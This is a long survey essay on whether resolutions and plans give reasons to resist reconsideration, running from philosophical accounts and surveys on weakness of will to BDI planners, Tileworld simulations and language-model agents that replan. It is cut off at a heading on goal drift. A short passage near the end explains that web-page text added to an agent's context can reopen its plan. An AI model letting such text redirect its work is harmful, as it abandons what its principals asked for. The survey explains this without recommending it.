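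Sun's argument rests on a comparison between resolutions and promises. If a friend promises to meet you at the airport, you can count on her and plan the rest of your day. Similarly, someone who resolves to watch only one episode of a television series before writing can count on an evening's work and set aside less time for writing tomorrow. Sun considers why promises bind. T. M. Scanlon answers that a person who breaks a promise has carelessly created an expectation in someone else, and Sun says that a person who breaks a resolution has done the same to herself. David Owens answers that people have an interest in having authority over what others do. Sun thinks that people also have an interest in authority over themselves, and that they fail to exercise it when they give in to temptation.

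She also appeals to how people explain themselves. A friend asked why she is doing yoga at six in the morning might say, "Because last night I told myself I would," and this seems a perfectly good answer. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Holton could accept it too. The friend may mean that she settled the question last night and isn't going to reopen it now.

Philosophers have been wary of such views because of bootstrapping. Sun replies that nobody raises this objection against promises, and that the same limits apply to promises and resolutions. If your friend promises to meet you at the airport and your flight is cancelled, she no longer has a reason to go. Similarly, if somebody resolves to walk to a particular bale of hay and the wind blows it away, he no longer has a reason to walk there. Philosophers disagree about immoral promises. Raz thinks that they bind, so that a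 person who makes one acts wrongly whatever she does, while Holly Smith thinks that they give no reason at all. Sun accepts either answer for immoral resolutions. Sun also holds that someone who resolves to watch television while knowing that she ought to work gains only a weak reason to watch it, because her resolution lacks agential authority.

On this account, other considerations can also outweigh a resolution. If a friend whose relationship has just ended wants company for a whole evening of television, Sun thinks being a good friend matters more than the manuscript. The two-day vow seems to work the same way. The thirsty woman has some reason to keep it but a better reason to drink, so Sun would not need Holton's special exception for trivial resolutions and justifiably strong desires.

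The source of the new reason remains unclear. Howard Sobel mocked the idea that people can make an act rational just by intending it, as though by saying "presto!" Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, takes the idea more seriously because of a case that Sobel describes. Someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and you keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. It seems a rational person could form that intention and take the nickel. But a rational person does not intend to do irrational things, so handing over the pencil must have become rational, although she had no reason to do it before and it is a slight bother.

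The offer has the same structure as the toxin puzzle but much smaller stakes, and the intention seems surprisingly easy by comparison. Anyone who thinks the intention is possible here needs to explain why it becomes impossible when the bother is a day's illness. An advocate of reasons could say that the intention gives a person a small reason, enough to outweigh the bother of passing a pencil but not a day's illness. But she may hand over the pencil out of politeness, or because she never thinks about it again, and in either case the intention need not have given her a reason.

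The comparison with promises has a more serious difficulty. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so if the diner has promised herself to stop at one glass, she can release herself at nine o'clock, when she wants another. Sun can reply that a self under temptation has no more right to do this than a friend has to release you from a promise you made to someone else. This reply requires the diner's morning self or her later self to have a claim that she cannot waive at the table. Hinchman rejects the comparison altogether, because he thinks that forming an intention does not create an obligation to oneself to act.

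If the comparison holds, the diner should stop even after deciding that the wine is best. Sun accepts that this would make the diner akratic. Sun thinks that acting against one's best judgment is never ideal, but can be more rational than following a mistaken judgment, and cites Nomy Arpaly's remark about a person who eats a cake against her own judgment when that judgment results from anorexia. The remark applies to the diner only if her judgment is also mistaken, which depends on how much weight her resolution has. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, explores whether a person can be strong-willed in acting against her best judgment. The diner who thinks she should have the wine and still refuses it may be an example.

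### The earlier self as a second opinion

A resolution might matter as evidence even if it gives no new reason to act. Someone who decided this morning to stop at one glass may take her decision as a sign that her reasons favour stopping. Mintoff lists this among several indirect ways an intention could matter, all of which Bratman had described without endorsing.

In *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement*, Shulman argues that a person's disagreement with her resolute self may defeat her new judgment. On this view, the person can stay resolute by attending to the disagreement, much as she might lose confidence in a sum if a colleague got a different answer.

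How far she should defer depends on how reliable each self is. Suppose that the diner is right about second glasses 90% of the time in the morning and 60% of the time at the table. Suppose also that her two selves make mistakes independently, and that she would otherwise think each answer equally likely. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the probability that the morning self is right is

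(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

The theatregoer who has just heard about the quartet is in the opposite position. If her earlier self was right 60% of the time and her better-informed present self is right 90% of the time, the probability that the earlier self is right is 0.14. The model therefore implies that one should hold firm in the first case and reconsider in this one, without a special rule for resolutions.

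The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a person's selves share her blind spots. The woman who feels guilty whenever she rests may have a long series of earlier selves who all agree that she should work. They may all be wrong for the same reason, so she should not treat each one's judgment as independent evidence.

A diner who follows this advice no longer has a conflict between judgment and resolution. Once she thinks there is an 86% chance that her morning self was right, she presumably stops judging that the second glass is best, so she can refuse it without being akratic. This result is attractive, and Holton has little reason to object to it, since the diner changes her judgment before acting. But the advice assumes that her two selves disagree about a question and that one of them is right. If she just values the wine more for an hour, she may reply that each self is right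 about what is best at its own time.

Hinchman also thinks the diner should rely on her earlier self, but as someone she trusts and not as a source of evidence. Her trust is meant to explain why, at nine o'clock, she should accept a decision she would drop if she deliberated again. He contrasts her with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. Ulysses needed only the rope to hold, but the diner expects to see some sense in stopping when the time comes. Hinchman models this relation between selves on children's trust in their caregivers.

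Hinchman explains the relation through storytelling. A toddler piling up pillows announces that he is building a fort to keep safe from the animals, and his story helps him organise what he does next. Hinchman thinks that an adult who forms an intention does something similar. She tells a story to her later self, who will look back after everything is over, and the self who has to act is a character in it. The diner's story might begin with one glass of wine and end with a finished chapter in the morning. At nine o'clock she may scoff at the story, but she can still feel drawn to its ending and carry on with it.

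The story has to be believable each time she tells it. This would count against someone who has broken the same resolution at thirty dinners in a row and makes it again without changing anything, since she can hardly believe her story.

On Hinchman's view, a diner who fully reconsiders and decides to have the wine has changed her mind, and her earlier decision loses its authority. He disagrees with Bratman about this case and is closer to Holton. A critic could add that drinking the wine fits a story too, perhaps about a woman who finally learned to enjoy an evening with her friends. Hinchman can answer that her morning's story is the one that guides her, but only as long as she has not reconsidered. Even then, it is unclear why she should find it rational to follow a story she scoffs at. Hinchman says he can only sketch that part of the explanation.

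In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero describes a less dramatic form of cooperation. A person engaged in a long activity can do her part today and rely on her future self to do the rest, because she expects to keep approving of the whole activity. She does not need to goad or manipulate herself. This fits the diner's writing on most days, but at dinner she cannot count on that approval.

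### Resolve as a capacity

Cohen and Handfield start from the capacities a person needs to act rationally. Michael Smith had named two, one for judging what is best and one for forming desires or intentions in line with that judgment. They add a third, resolve, to explain cases like Rosemary's, which they base on an example by Frank Jackson. Rosemary believes on religious and moral grounds that she should not have an abortion, but decides to have one. At the clinic she loses her nerve for fear of the pain and leaves. She does what she thinks best, but Cohen and Handfield think she is weak-willed in leaving, because her intention changed out of fear and not because of her judgment.

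They also broaden resolve from a capacity to maintain intentions to a capacity to stop deliberating, because people who dither endlessly before deciding seem to have much the same defect as people who keep changing their minds. Their extreme example is the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who finds a further reason behind every reason and claims he has never been able to begin or finish anything.

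Cohen and Handfield accept Holton's view that resolve works by blocking reconsideration, but they object to how he justifies it. Holton thinks it is rational to have a tendency not to reconsider when one's judgment will be worse than before, and a tendency to reconsider when circumstances prove importantly different from what one expected. Someone about to undergo a painful medical procedure may be in both situations, because she is frightened and has learned that she minds pain more than she thought. Both tendencies are good ones to have, so she seems to be rational whichever she follows. They conclude that Holton makes rational action too easy. He could specify the tendencies more finely, but if he made them fit every case, he would just be saying that people act rationally when they do what benefits them.

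Cohen and Handfield propose instead that resolve is partly what makes someone an agent. People face temptations that come and go, and without some way to make earlier judgments last, their reasoning would not affect what they do. To say when resolve is called for, they distinguish three cases in which a jogger's judgment changes or doesn't settle what to do. He may think on Monday that he should start on Tuesday, and on Tuesday that Wednesday would do as well, only because Tuesday has arrived. He may learn that jogging is much less healthy than he believed. Or he may know that he should run four days a week but have no reason to favour any particular day. He should change his plan in response to the evidence about health, unless he is using it as an excuse. In the other two cases, changing his mind is a typical form of weakness.

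The diner's judgment has changed because the wine is now in front of her, so she resembles the jogger on Tuesday. Cohen and Handfield would call her weak-willed for giving up her policy, even if she were an unusual person who always gained by giving in. Their criterion is whether resolve benefits typical creatures like us in such cases.

This raises Smart's Problem again. If the diner can tell that she is not typical, it is hard to see why she should be guided by what is good for people who are. Cohen and Handfield would answer that resolve is essential to agency in creatures like us, whether or not it benefits us on a given occasion. That seems right about someone who can never finish anything, but the diner who has one extra glass is still clearly an agent. Cohen and Handfield say they are not confident that they can defend such an account conclusively.

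They also leave the diner who has already reconsidered in a difficult position. If she drinks, she fails in resolve, and if she refuses, she acts against what she now judges best. They consider that Rosemary, at the clinic, may be unable to act rationally whatever she does, and their reasoning seems to apply to the diner too.

### What people call weakness of will

Cohen and Handfield rely on the intuition that Rosemary is weak-willed, and Holton originally claimed that his definition matched what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". Researchers can test such claims by surveying people. Their surveys show how people use the phrase, but not whether the diner is rational to refuse the wine.

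Mele challenged Holton in *Weakness of will and akrasia* (2010) by surveying students. He asked students to say what weakness of will is, and 11 of them, about 15%, mentioned doing something one believes one should not do. Only one mentioned doing something one had decided or resolved not to do. When he offered students both descriptions, 49% chose the one about belief, 33% the one about decisions, and 18% neither. He then described Joe, who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit smoking but never manages to decide to quit. Joe breaks no resolution, yet 80% of students agreed that he "displays some weakness of will". Mele concluded that people count both acting against one's judgment and acting against one's resolution as weakness of will.

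May and Holton found problems with these studies. People are better at applying a word to cases than at defining it. Joe says he will have to "psych himself up" to decide, so readers may think he resolved to decide and failed to. The word "some" also makes the statement very easy to accept. When Mele instead asked whether Joe does *not* display any weakness of will, only 58% disagreed.

They therefore ran experiments that varied judgment and resolution separately. In the first, 97 people, mostly undergraduates, each read one of four stories. Newman thinks he should diet and plans to, but eats doughnuts. Christabel plans an affair she thinks is wrong, and has it. Rocky decides to play football although he thinks it best not to, then stays away out of fear. Kima thinks it best to seduce a colleague, and does. The second experiment used 274 students and four versions of one story, in which Carl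 thinks that, because of his health, it is best not to go skydiving. Participants rated their agreement that the character displays weakness of will from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

| What the person acts against | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgment and resolution | 5.57 (Newman) | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | 4.29 (Christabel) | 3.00 |
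| Resolution only | 4.19 (Rocky) | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 (Kima) | 2.00 |

In the first experiment, breaking a resolution raised the average rating by about 1.2 points and acting against one's judgment raised it by about 1.3. In the second, the figures were about 1.3 and 0.7. Each failing had a significant effect in both experiments, but neither alone led most people to agree. May and Holton conclude that weakness of will is a cluster concept, which people apply more confidently when a case has more of its typical features. Holton thus gave up his claim about ordinary usage, but he can keep his definition as an account of a distinct failing.

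Rocky's story has the same structure as Rosemary's. Half of the people surveyed agreed that he was weak-willed, 27% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. If people would respond to Rosemary as they did to Rocky, the intuition that Cohen and Handfield begin from is less widely shared than they might have hoped.

The low ratings in the second experiment puzzled May and Holton, who suspected that skydiving was too morally neutral. In a third experiment, with 117 students, Phil resolves to stay at home and read either French literature or Nazi texts, but goes out with friends instead. When the friends planned to pick fights with immigrant children, the ratings averaged 5.73 and 5.52, depending on what Phil had resolved to read. When they planned only a pizza and a film, the averages were 5.23 and 4.89. The difference between the two outings was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045),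 and the choice of reading made no significant difference.

Later work made the concept look broader still. Doucet and Turri (2014) found that people often call someone weak-willed for *lacking* certain commitments, if they associate the action with weakness of will, and that they do this more readily when an action turns out badly. Beebe (2013) looked at how hasty revision interacts with the reasonableness of what a person had resolved to do, and at whether people call addicts weak-willed. Reasonableness matters because Holton counts only unreasonable revisions as weakness, and May and Holton deliberately did not test that part of his definition. They also did not test anyone like the diner, whose judgment changes along with her desire. Rocky breaks his resolution without acting against his judgment only because the resolution itself went against his judgment.

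Messerli and colleagues asked 505 participants about rationality directly. Participants imagined either that a colleague had brought in their favourite pastries a few days into a diet, or that a favourite film was starting when they needed to write a job application. They said how much they valued each option and what they would do, and rated how rational their choice was from −3 to 3. Of the 121 who chose the pastry or the film, 54 had valued the other option more, compared with only 19 of the 384 who chose the diet or the application.

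People rated their choices as less rational when they chose what they valued less. But their ratings depended much more on whether they had chosen the option that the researchers assumed people think they ought to take. Those who kept to the diet or wrote the letter, despite valuing the alternative more, rated themselves as more rational than those who chose the pastry or the film and valued it more. This suggests that many people would call the diner rational for refusing a glass that she values more, if she thinks she ought to refuse it. However, the most relevant group had only 19 members, and all of them were rating choices they had only imagined making. The film story also produced much the same pattern without mentioning a resolution, so the participants may have been responding to what they thought they ought to do rather than to having resolved to do it.

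## Setting how readily an artificial planner reconsiders

At the end of his 1992 paper, Bratman conjectured that the designer of an artificial planner may build in whatever strategy of reconsideration comes close to giving the best long-run results, even if a reflective person could not accept that strategy in every case. The designer only has to choose how readily the planner will reconsider, whereas any answer to the diner's problem has to make sense to the diner, who can see the wine and knows how much she would enjoy it.

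### The designer's position

Suppose a warehouse uses several delivery robots. If no robot may change its route after setting off, each delivers 95 parcels a day. If a robot may change route whenever this would obviously save it time, each delivers 90, because the robots can no longer predict where the others will be and keep blocking the aisles. Under the strict rule, a robot will sometimes take the long way round despite an obvious shortcut. A person who followed such a rule for the sake of its results would have to explain to herself why she was ignoring a better result now, which is Smart's Problem, but the robots' designer can choose between the rules just by comparing 95 with 90.

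Bratman allows that the best strategy for a machine may include the exception he requires of people, that they reconsider whenever doing so is obviously worthwhile. But he thinks the case for building this exception into a machine depends entirely on its results, and in some situations McClennen's resolute choice may produce better results. If the billionaire in the toxin puzzle could read a robot's program, a designer who wanted the million dollars would have good reason to program the robot to drink the toxin.

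Two replies reject separate standards for people and machines. Smith argues that people's supposed ability to evaluate their own reasoning does not justify the distinction. He says that scheduling steadies the plans of both, and he doubts that people can override all their rules by reflecting on them. DeHelian and McClennen deny that McClennen defended the unrestricted two-tier account Bratman attributed to him. They say that the view he did defend reduces Smart's Problem, as Bratman's does, and is consistent with Bratman's central analysis of plans. They add that this view gives no reason to judge people and machines differently.

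Smith's reply works if Bratman is contrasting two kinds of reasoner. But Bratman says that a view about reasonable stability depends on the project it is for, and the same person can take part in both projects. Holton's parents, deciding what to teach children in a world full of toxin offers, choose habits from outside, much as a designer does. Smart's Problem would also arise for a machine that examined its own strategies and required a justification for each act. DeHelian and McClennen's reply is harder to assess without settling whether a person with the vial in front of her can accept a policy of drinking it, which is what McClennen and Bratman originally disagreed about.

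### How a new option gets past a plan

Bratman, Israel and Pollack outlined an artificial planner in their 1988 paper *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Most planning programs at the time searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal, and their designers assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists studied how to choose from a given list of options. A robot has to find its options and choose between them while the world is changing.

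The planner has stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, and a library of methods. It believes something only in the sense that its store of beliefs contains it.

1. One component looks for ways to carry out the plans it already has. If the planner intends to read a certain book today, this component might suggest the library and the bookshop.
2. Another component suggests options when something in the environment changes, such as a friend's offer to lend the book.
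3. A compatibility filter compares each option with the existing plans. Options that fit go on to deliberation.
4. At the same time, a filter override checks each option against a list of conditions that the designer has chosen. If an option conflicts with a plan but meets one of these conditions, it goes on to deliberation anyway, together with the intended action that it conflicts with.
5. Deliberation compares the options it receives and adds the winner to the planner's intentions. It may well keep the original plan.

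The planner therefore ignores an option only if the option conflicts with a plan and fails to trigger the override. More detailed plans conflict with more options, so a planner that leaves details open has fewer occasions to reconsider. For example, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book, since one could use a credit card.

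A designer might keep the filter much faster than deliberation by having it check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a fast filter may make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the plans, so the planner wastes time on them. A "clogged" filter blocks some options that would have fitted the plans, so the planner can miss an opportunity.

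### Too cautious or too bold

Bratman and colleagues call a planner cautious when an option that conflicts with its plans triggers the override, and bold when such an option does not. Either caution or boldness can be the right response. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a faulty video display. It assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, decides to replace it, and brings a new tube. The table shows six things that might then happen.

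| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast off | Yes | Turns it up, saving an expensive tube | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Yes | Repairs it, but loses more time deciding than the repair was worth | No |
| The old tube is repairable, but will probably fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No |
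| There is a spare tube on site, but it is worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Uses its own tube, as it would have done after deliberating | Yes |
| The spare tube is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | Uses the worse tube | No |
| The spare tube is slightly better, but comparing them would keep Rosie from important work | No | Uses the worse tube and gets on with the work | Yes |

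Rosie uses the worse tube in both of the last two cases, but Bratman and colleagues criticise the design only where comparing the tubes would have been easy. In the other case, finding and fitting the better tube would have left Rosie worse off overall.

A designer cannot remove one kind of mistake without risking more of the other. Tubes are expensive, so Rosie may do well to reconsider whenever it finds an alternative to replacing one. It will then sometimes think hard about a tube that is too old to be worth repairing. If the designer narrows the override to prevent this, Rosie may not notice when a display only needs its contrast turned up. The choice between two similar tubes matters much less, so it may be better for Rosie not to reconsider it, even if it occasionally fits the worse one.

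Bratman and colleagues also suggest letting a planner adjust its own override, so that it does some of the tuning the designer would otherwise do. It can make the override harder to trigger when it notices that it often deliberates without benefit, and easier when it notices that it is missing opportunities. It still assesses the override by how well it works over many cases, so it need not ask whether a particular decision to ignore an option was justified.

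### What ends a commitment

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) used formal logic to specify when an agent can drop its goals. An agent with what they call a fanatical commitment keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it cannot. An agent with a relativised commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that some specified condition holds. For example, Rosie might be committed to fixing the display only as long as somebody needs the terminal. The condition can also concern what another agent intends, which let Cohen and Levesque begin to account for commitments between agents.

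Cohen and Levesque defined intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman and treat intention as a separate state (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). They represent each way the world might be as a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. The agent takes some of the branches it believes are open as goals, and it intends some of those. It can therefore intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending to be in pain. If the dentist has a painless method, the agent has not failed at anything it intended.

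Because intentions are separate in this logic, Rao and Georgeff can define several commitment strategies by stating what must happen before an intention ends.

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has done what it intended |
| Single-minded | it believes that it has done it, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | it believes that it has done it, or no longer has it as a goal |

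An open-minded agent also gives up an intention it comes to think impossible, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe its goals are achievable. Their "until" does not require the awaited event to happen, so a blindly committed agent may keep an intention forever.

If the theatregoer were blindly committed, she would keep trying to see the play after the theatre had cancelled it, which Bratman thinks no rational person can intend to do. If she were single-minded, she would go home when the play was cancelled, but if it went ahead she would sit through it even after she had stopped wanting to see it. If she were open-minded, she would leave once she no longer wanted to see it. None of these strategies determines whether she should think about the string quartet. She can still see the play and still has that goal, so her commitment continues, and she needs something like an override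 to make her compare the two.

The strategies also give different results under temptation. At nine o'clock, working that evening may no longer be one of the diner's goals. If so, an open-minded diner drops her policy, while a single-minded one keeps it because she can still stop at one glass. But a single-minded person would also keep a vow to go two days without water, as long as she still could. Holton wants the diner to keep her policy and the thirsty woman to abandon her vow, so his rule must take into account why a goal has changed as well as whether it has.

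Rao and Georgeff (1995) had practical uses in mind, including air traffic control, telecommunications networks and medical services. Blind commitment would be dangerous in some of these. For example, a blindly committed air traffic control system might keep directing an aircraft to a runway that had closed.

Logicians have since developed several formal systems of this kind. *BDI Logics* (2015) reviews those of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, along with KARO, a framework based on a logic of actions and their results. Cariani notes that some logicians have also used comparisons with belief revision to study how a planner should revise its intentions. Suppose Rosie planned to replace the tube, borrow a trolley to take the old one to the store, and then repair a printer. If Rosie turns up the contrast instead of replacing the tube, it should drop its plan to borrow the trolley but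 still repair the printer. Consistency alone doesn't require this, because Rosie could still borrow the trolley with nothing to carry, so the planner also has to keep a record of what each intention is for.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Bratman and colleagues did not specify what should trigger an override. Pollack and a colleague, Ringuette, tried out one answer in a simulation called Tileworld, which Cariani describes. An agent moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a certain number of points, obstacles block some of the squares, and new holes appear as the agent works. Pollack and Ringuette meant the grid to represent an office where a robot delivers messages.

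In their version, the override is triggered when a new hole is worth more than the current one by at least some margin, *v*, which the designer sets. The agent then deliberates. One of their methods of deliberation gives each hole a likely value:

likely value = points / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles needed).

The distances to the tiles presumably count double because the agent has to walk to each tile and push it back to the hole. The override and deliberation can disagree, as some hypothetical holes show.

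| Hole | Points | Distance from agent | Distances to tiles | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 12 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 12/12 = 1.0 |
| New hole, far away | 20 | 10 | 5 and 10 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| New hole, close by | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |

If *v* is 5, the distant hole triggers the override because it is worth 8 points more, and the agent deliberates and finds that its current target is better. The nearby hole doesn't trigger the override because it is worth 2 points less, although it has more than three times the likely value. The designer could let it through by setting *v* at −3, but the agent would then have to consider every hole worth more than 9 points. Deliberation here takes only a little arithmetic, so the agent might as well do without the override. Pollack and Ringuette accepted that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple.

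Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a variant of Tileworld to study how often an agent should reconsider. Their agents reconsidered at fixed intervals. A cautious agent reconsidered at every time step, a bold agent only after completing its current intention, and others came in between. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how much time planning took. In a slowly changing world, the bold agents did better because they wasted no time on deliberation. In a world that changed very fast, the cautious agents did best. Performance also depended on how much information the agents had and how likely their actions were to have the intended effect. Cariani would rather call the bold agents stubborn, since never changing one's plans isn't especially bold.

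A simple calculation shows why the two factors interact. Suppose a robot needs 10 steps to reach a target, each taking 1 unit of time. At each step the target has some chance of disappearing, but the robot finds out only when it deliberates or arrives. It then starts again towards another target, also 10 steps away. The table gives the average number of targets it reaches in 1,000 units of time.

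| When the robot deliberates | 1% chance per step, deliberation takes 0.1 | 1% chance, deliberation takes 1 | 10% chance, deliberation takes 0.1 | 10% chance, deliberation takes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 86.0 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 26.8 |
| Every five steps | 90.9 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 36.5 |
| Every ten steps | 89.5 | 82.2 | 34.5 | 31.7 |
| At the start, and whenever a target disappears | 93.6 | 85.6 | 52.7 | 46.4 |

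Of the fixed intervals, the longest works best when the world changes slowly and deliberation takes a long time, and the shortest works best when the world changes fast and deliberation is quick. In the other two cases, an interval of five steps works best. So a designer needs to know how long deliberation takes, as well as how fast the world changes, to decide how often the robot should deliberate.

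The last row gives the best result in every column. This supports Cariani's view that an agent should reconsider because something relevant has changed, not just because time has passed. But that row assumes that noticing the target has gone takes the robot no time. In the slow world with slow deliberation, if watching the target took more than about 0.05 units of time per step, the robot would do better to walk all ten steps without looking.

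### Calculating whether to deliberate

A planner could also work out each time whether deliberating is worth it. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, call this meta-reasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. A chess player does this when she asks whether her choice of opening is worth thinking about. They stress that the value of acting can change while the planner is thinking. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, could not reach a decision before a 48-hour test was complete, but a doctor often has to decide on the early evidence.

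They compare three approaches. In one, the agent has a fixed set of procedures for responding to events and divides its time between them. The procedures give better answers the longer they run. In another, which Russell and Wefald developed, the agent chooses at every moment between deliberating and acting, based on which has the higher expected value.

Suppose that replacing the tube as planned is worth 10 units to Rosie, and that deliberating takes time worth 2 units. If there is a 25% chance that deliberation will turn up something worth 16, the expected value of deliberating is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 10 − 2 = 9.5, so Rosie should replace the tube. If the chance is 40%, the expected value is 10.4 and Rosie should deliberate. The two are equal when the chance is one in three. Rosie still needs an estimate of the chance, and working one out for each display could take longer than deliberating.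 The designer might build in an estimate based on records of earlier repairs, but Rosie would then again be relying on something like a habit.

The remaining approach is bounded optimality, which defines the best agent as one that does as well as possible with its computing resources. This is very close to Bratman's conjecture. A bounded-optimal robot may make a choice that a little more thought would have improved, but this isn't a flaw if every program that would have stopped to think does worse overall.

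Schut, Wooldridge and colleagues also built Tileworld agents that calculate whether to deliberate. In one model that Cariani describes, the agent estimates how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated, and divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by that number. If the result is larger than its distance from the hole it is heading for, it carries on. Otherwise it deliberates. An agent 4 steps from its hole, with an average distance of 10, carries on if it thinks two holes have appeared (10/2 = 5), but deliberates if it thinks five have (10/5 = 2). The rule makes some sense, because the more holes have appeared, the more likely it is that one is nearby.

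Cariani objects that the choice of numbers is somewhat arbitrary, since the new holes' point values and distance should matter too. He also doubts that the comparison is meta-reasoning in any interesting sense. The agent does a rough check of its surroundings, and calling this an estimate of the value of deliberating adds little. This seems right, but it does not necessarily count against the model. Bratman thought people normally rely on quick responses to salient facts, and a rough check may be about as close to that as a program on a grid can get.

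Cariani proposes his own test for the override. People and planners may not know how good an option is overall, but they usually know some of the things that make it good, such as how many points a hole is worth or how far away it is. He suggests that an option should trigger the override if it beats the current plan by a large enough margin in at least one such respect, with a separate margin for each. Suppose an agent needs 50 points as soon as possible and has 47. It is heading for a 10-point hole 8 steps away when a 3-point hole opens 2 steps away. The new hole would not trigger the override under a test that compares only points. It can do so under Cariani's test because it is much closer, or because it would take the agent to 50.

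The test is quick and doesn't depend on the details of Tileworld, but it becomes more permissive as the number of respects grows. Suppose there are ten, and in each a useless option has a 5% chance of looking good enough, independently of the others. About 40% of useless options would then trigger the override, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. To reduce this to 5%, the designer would have to set each margin high enough that a useless option had only about a 1 in 200 chance of passing it, and the agent would then miss more of the good options. Cariani leaves open how his test would compare with others in simulations.

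Decades after the early experiments, according to Cariani, the standard AI textbook still notes Bratman's influence, and researchers still build on the division into beliefs, desires and intentions. They have also kept the idea that a planner should deliberate sparingly. But much of the later work has dropped the filter override, which Wooldridge explicitly leaves out of his textbook account. Cariani says the standard tool for decisions in sequence is the partially observable Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts repeatedly without being able to see the whole state of the world. A complete solution specifies in advance what to do after every possible observation, so an agent that had one would never need to reconsider. For most real problems nobody can compute a complete solution, so the designer still has to decide when the agent should reconsider.

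### Planners without temptation

A Tileworld agent may learn that its hole has disappeared or that a better one has opened, but it does not come to value a 3-point hole like a 15-point one just because it is close. So the simulations test how well habits of reconsideration deal with new information, the subject of Bratman's 1992 account. They do not test Holton's rule that people should not reconsider when all that has changed is that they now feel the desire they expected.

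The rule would need a different sort of agent. Suppose a robot heading for a 12-point hole multiplies the points of any other hole by five, but only while it is within two steps of that hole. When it passes a 3-point hole, it temporarily values that hole at 15. With *v* set at 2, this triggers the override. Deliberation will not correct the mistake if it uses the same inflated figure, so the robot may well go to the 3-point hole instead. Raising *v* to 4 would prevent this, but the robot would then also ignore a distant hole that really was worth 15. No setting of *v* would make the robot ignore the first hole and consider the second, because it values both at 3 points more than its target.

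To follow Holton's rule, the robot would need an override that ignores any apparent gain that comes from being close to a hole. It would then pass the 3-point hole and still stop for the distant one, but it would also pass a nearby hole that was truly worth 15. To follow Bratman's no-regret condition, the robot could deliberate using the values it expects to have after moving on, which are 3 for the nearby hole and 12 for its target. It would then also stop for the nearby 15-point hole, but it would have to deliberate every time it passed a hole and know its true values in advance. A designer could run both robots to see which scored more, and the result would presumably depend on how long deliberation takes and how well the robot predicts its later values.

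Cariani's test, which has a planner reconsider whenever an option is much better in one obvious respect, would do badly here. The diner can judge at once and without effort how pleasant a drink would be, and a second glass would be much more pleasant than stopping at one. A planner using the test would therefore reopen her policy at every dinner. Cariani proposes the test for artificial agents and leaves open how far it applies to people.

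The designer of the distorted robot can also delete the line that multiplies by five, a remedy the diner lacks. This is easy in Tileworld, where somebody wrote the valuation as a formula, but much harder in a planner built on a language model.

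## Keeping language-model agents to their plans

A language model produces text one piece at a time, based on its training and on the preceding text, called its context. An agent built on a language model also has software that lets it act, such as by running commands or opening web pages. The software adds each result to the context, and the model then produces the next action.

### A plan held as text

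Part of a language-model agent's plan is in its context, which holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any notes the agent has written. The rest consists of tendencies from training, such as finishing tasks. A basic agent has no separate store of intentions and no filter like the one in Bratman and colleagues' planner. When it opens a web page, the page's text is added to the same context as its instructions and can influence everything the model writes afterwards. Any new text can therefore reopen the plan, even if nobody meant it to.

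*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose language model, at each step, either outputs an action or writes a new plan followed by an action. A new plan replaces the old one in the context. Whether the agent reconsiders depends only on whether the model begins its output with a plan.

### How often to plan again

Paglieri and colleagues first had a model, Llama 3.3 70B, plan at fixed intervals. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game, and in a search through a network that the agent could only partly see, with 100 runs of each. In both, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step was the most likely to go back to the place it had just left, but the agent that never planned also did this a lot.

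Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning makes behaviour unstable, because each new plan is imperfect and may take the agent in a different direction from the last. Longer contexts may also have made it harder for the model to pick out what mattered. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did badly in slow worlds because deliberation used up time, but that cannot be the explanation here, since both environments paused while the agent planned.

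Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, first on 1,024 example games and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress in the game. It scored slightly higher than the larger model without this training (0.387 against 0.379) and produced 85% less text. The training thus shaped the model's habit of reconsideration according to the habit's long-run results, as Bratman conjectured a designer could.

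### Drifting from an assigned goal

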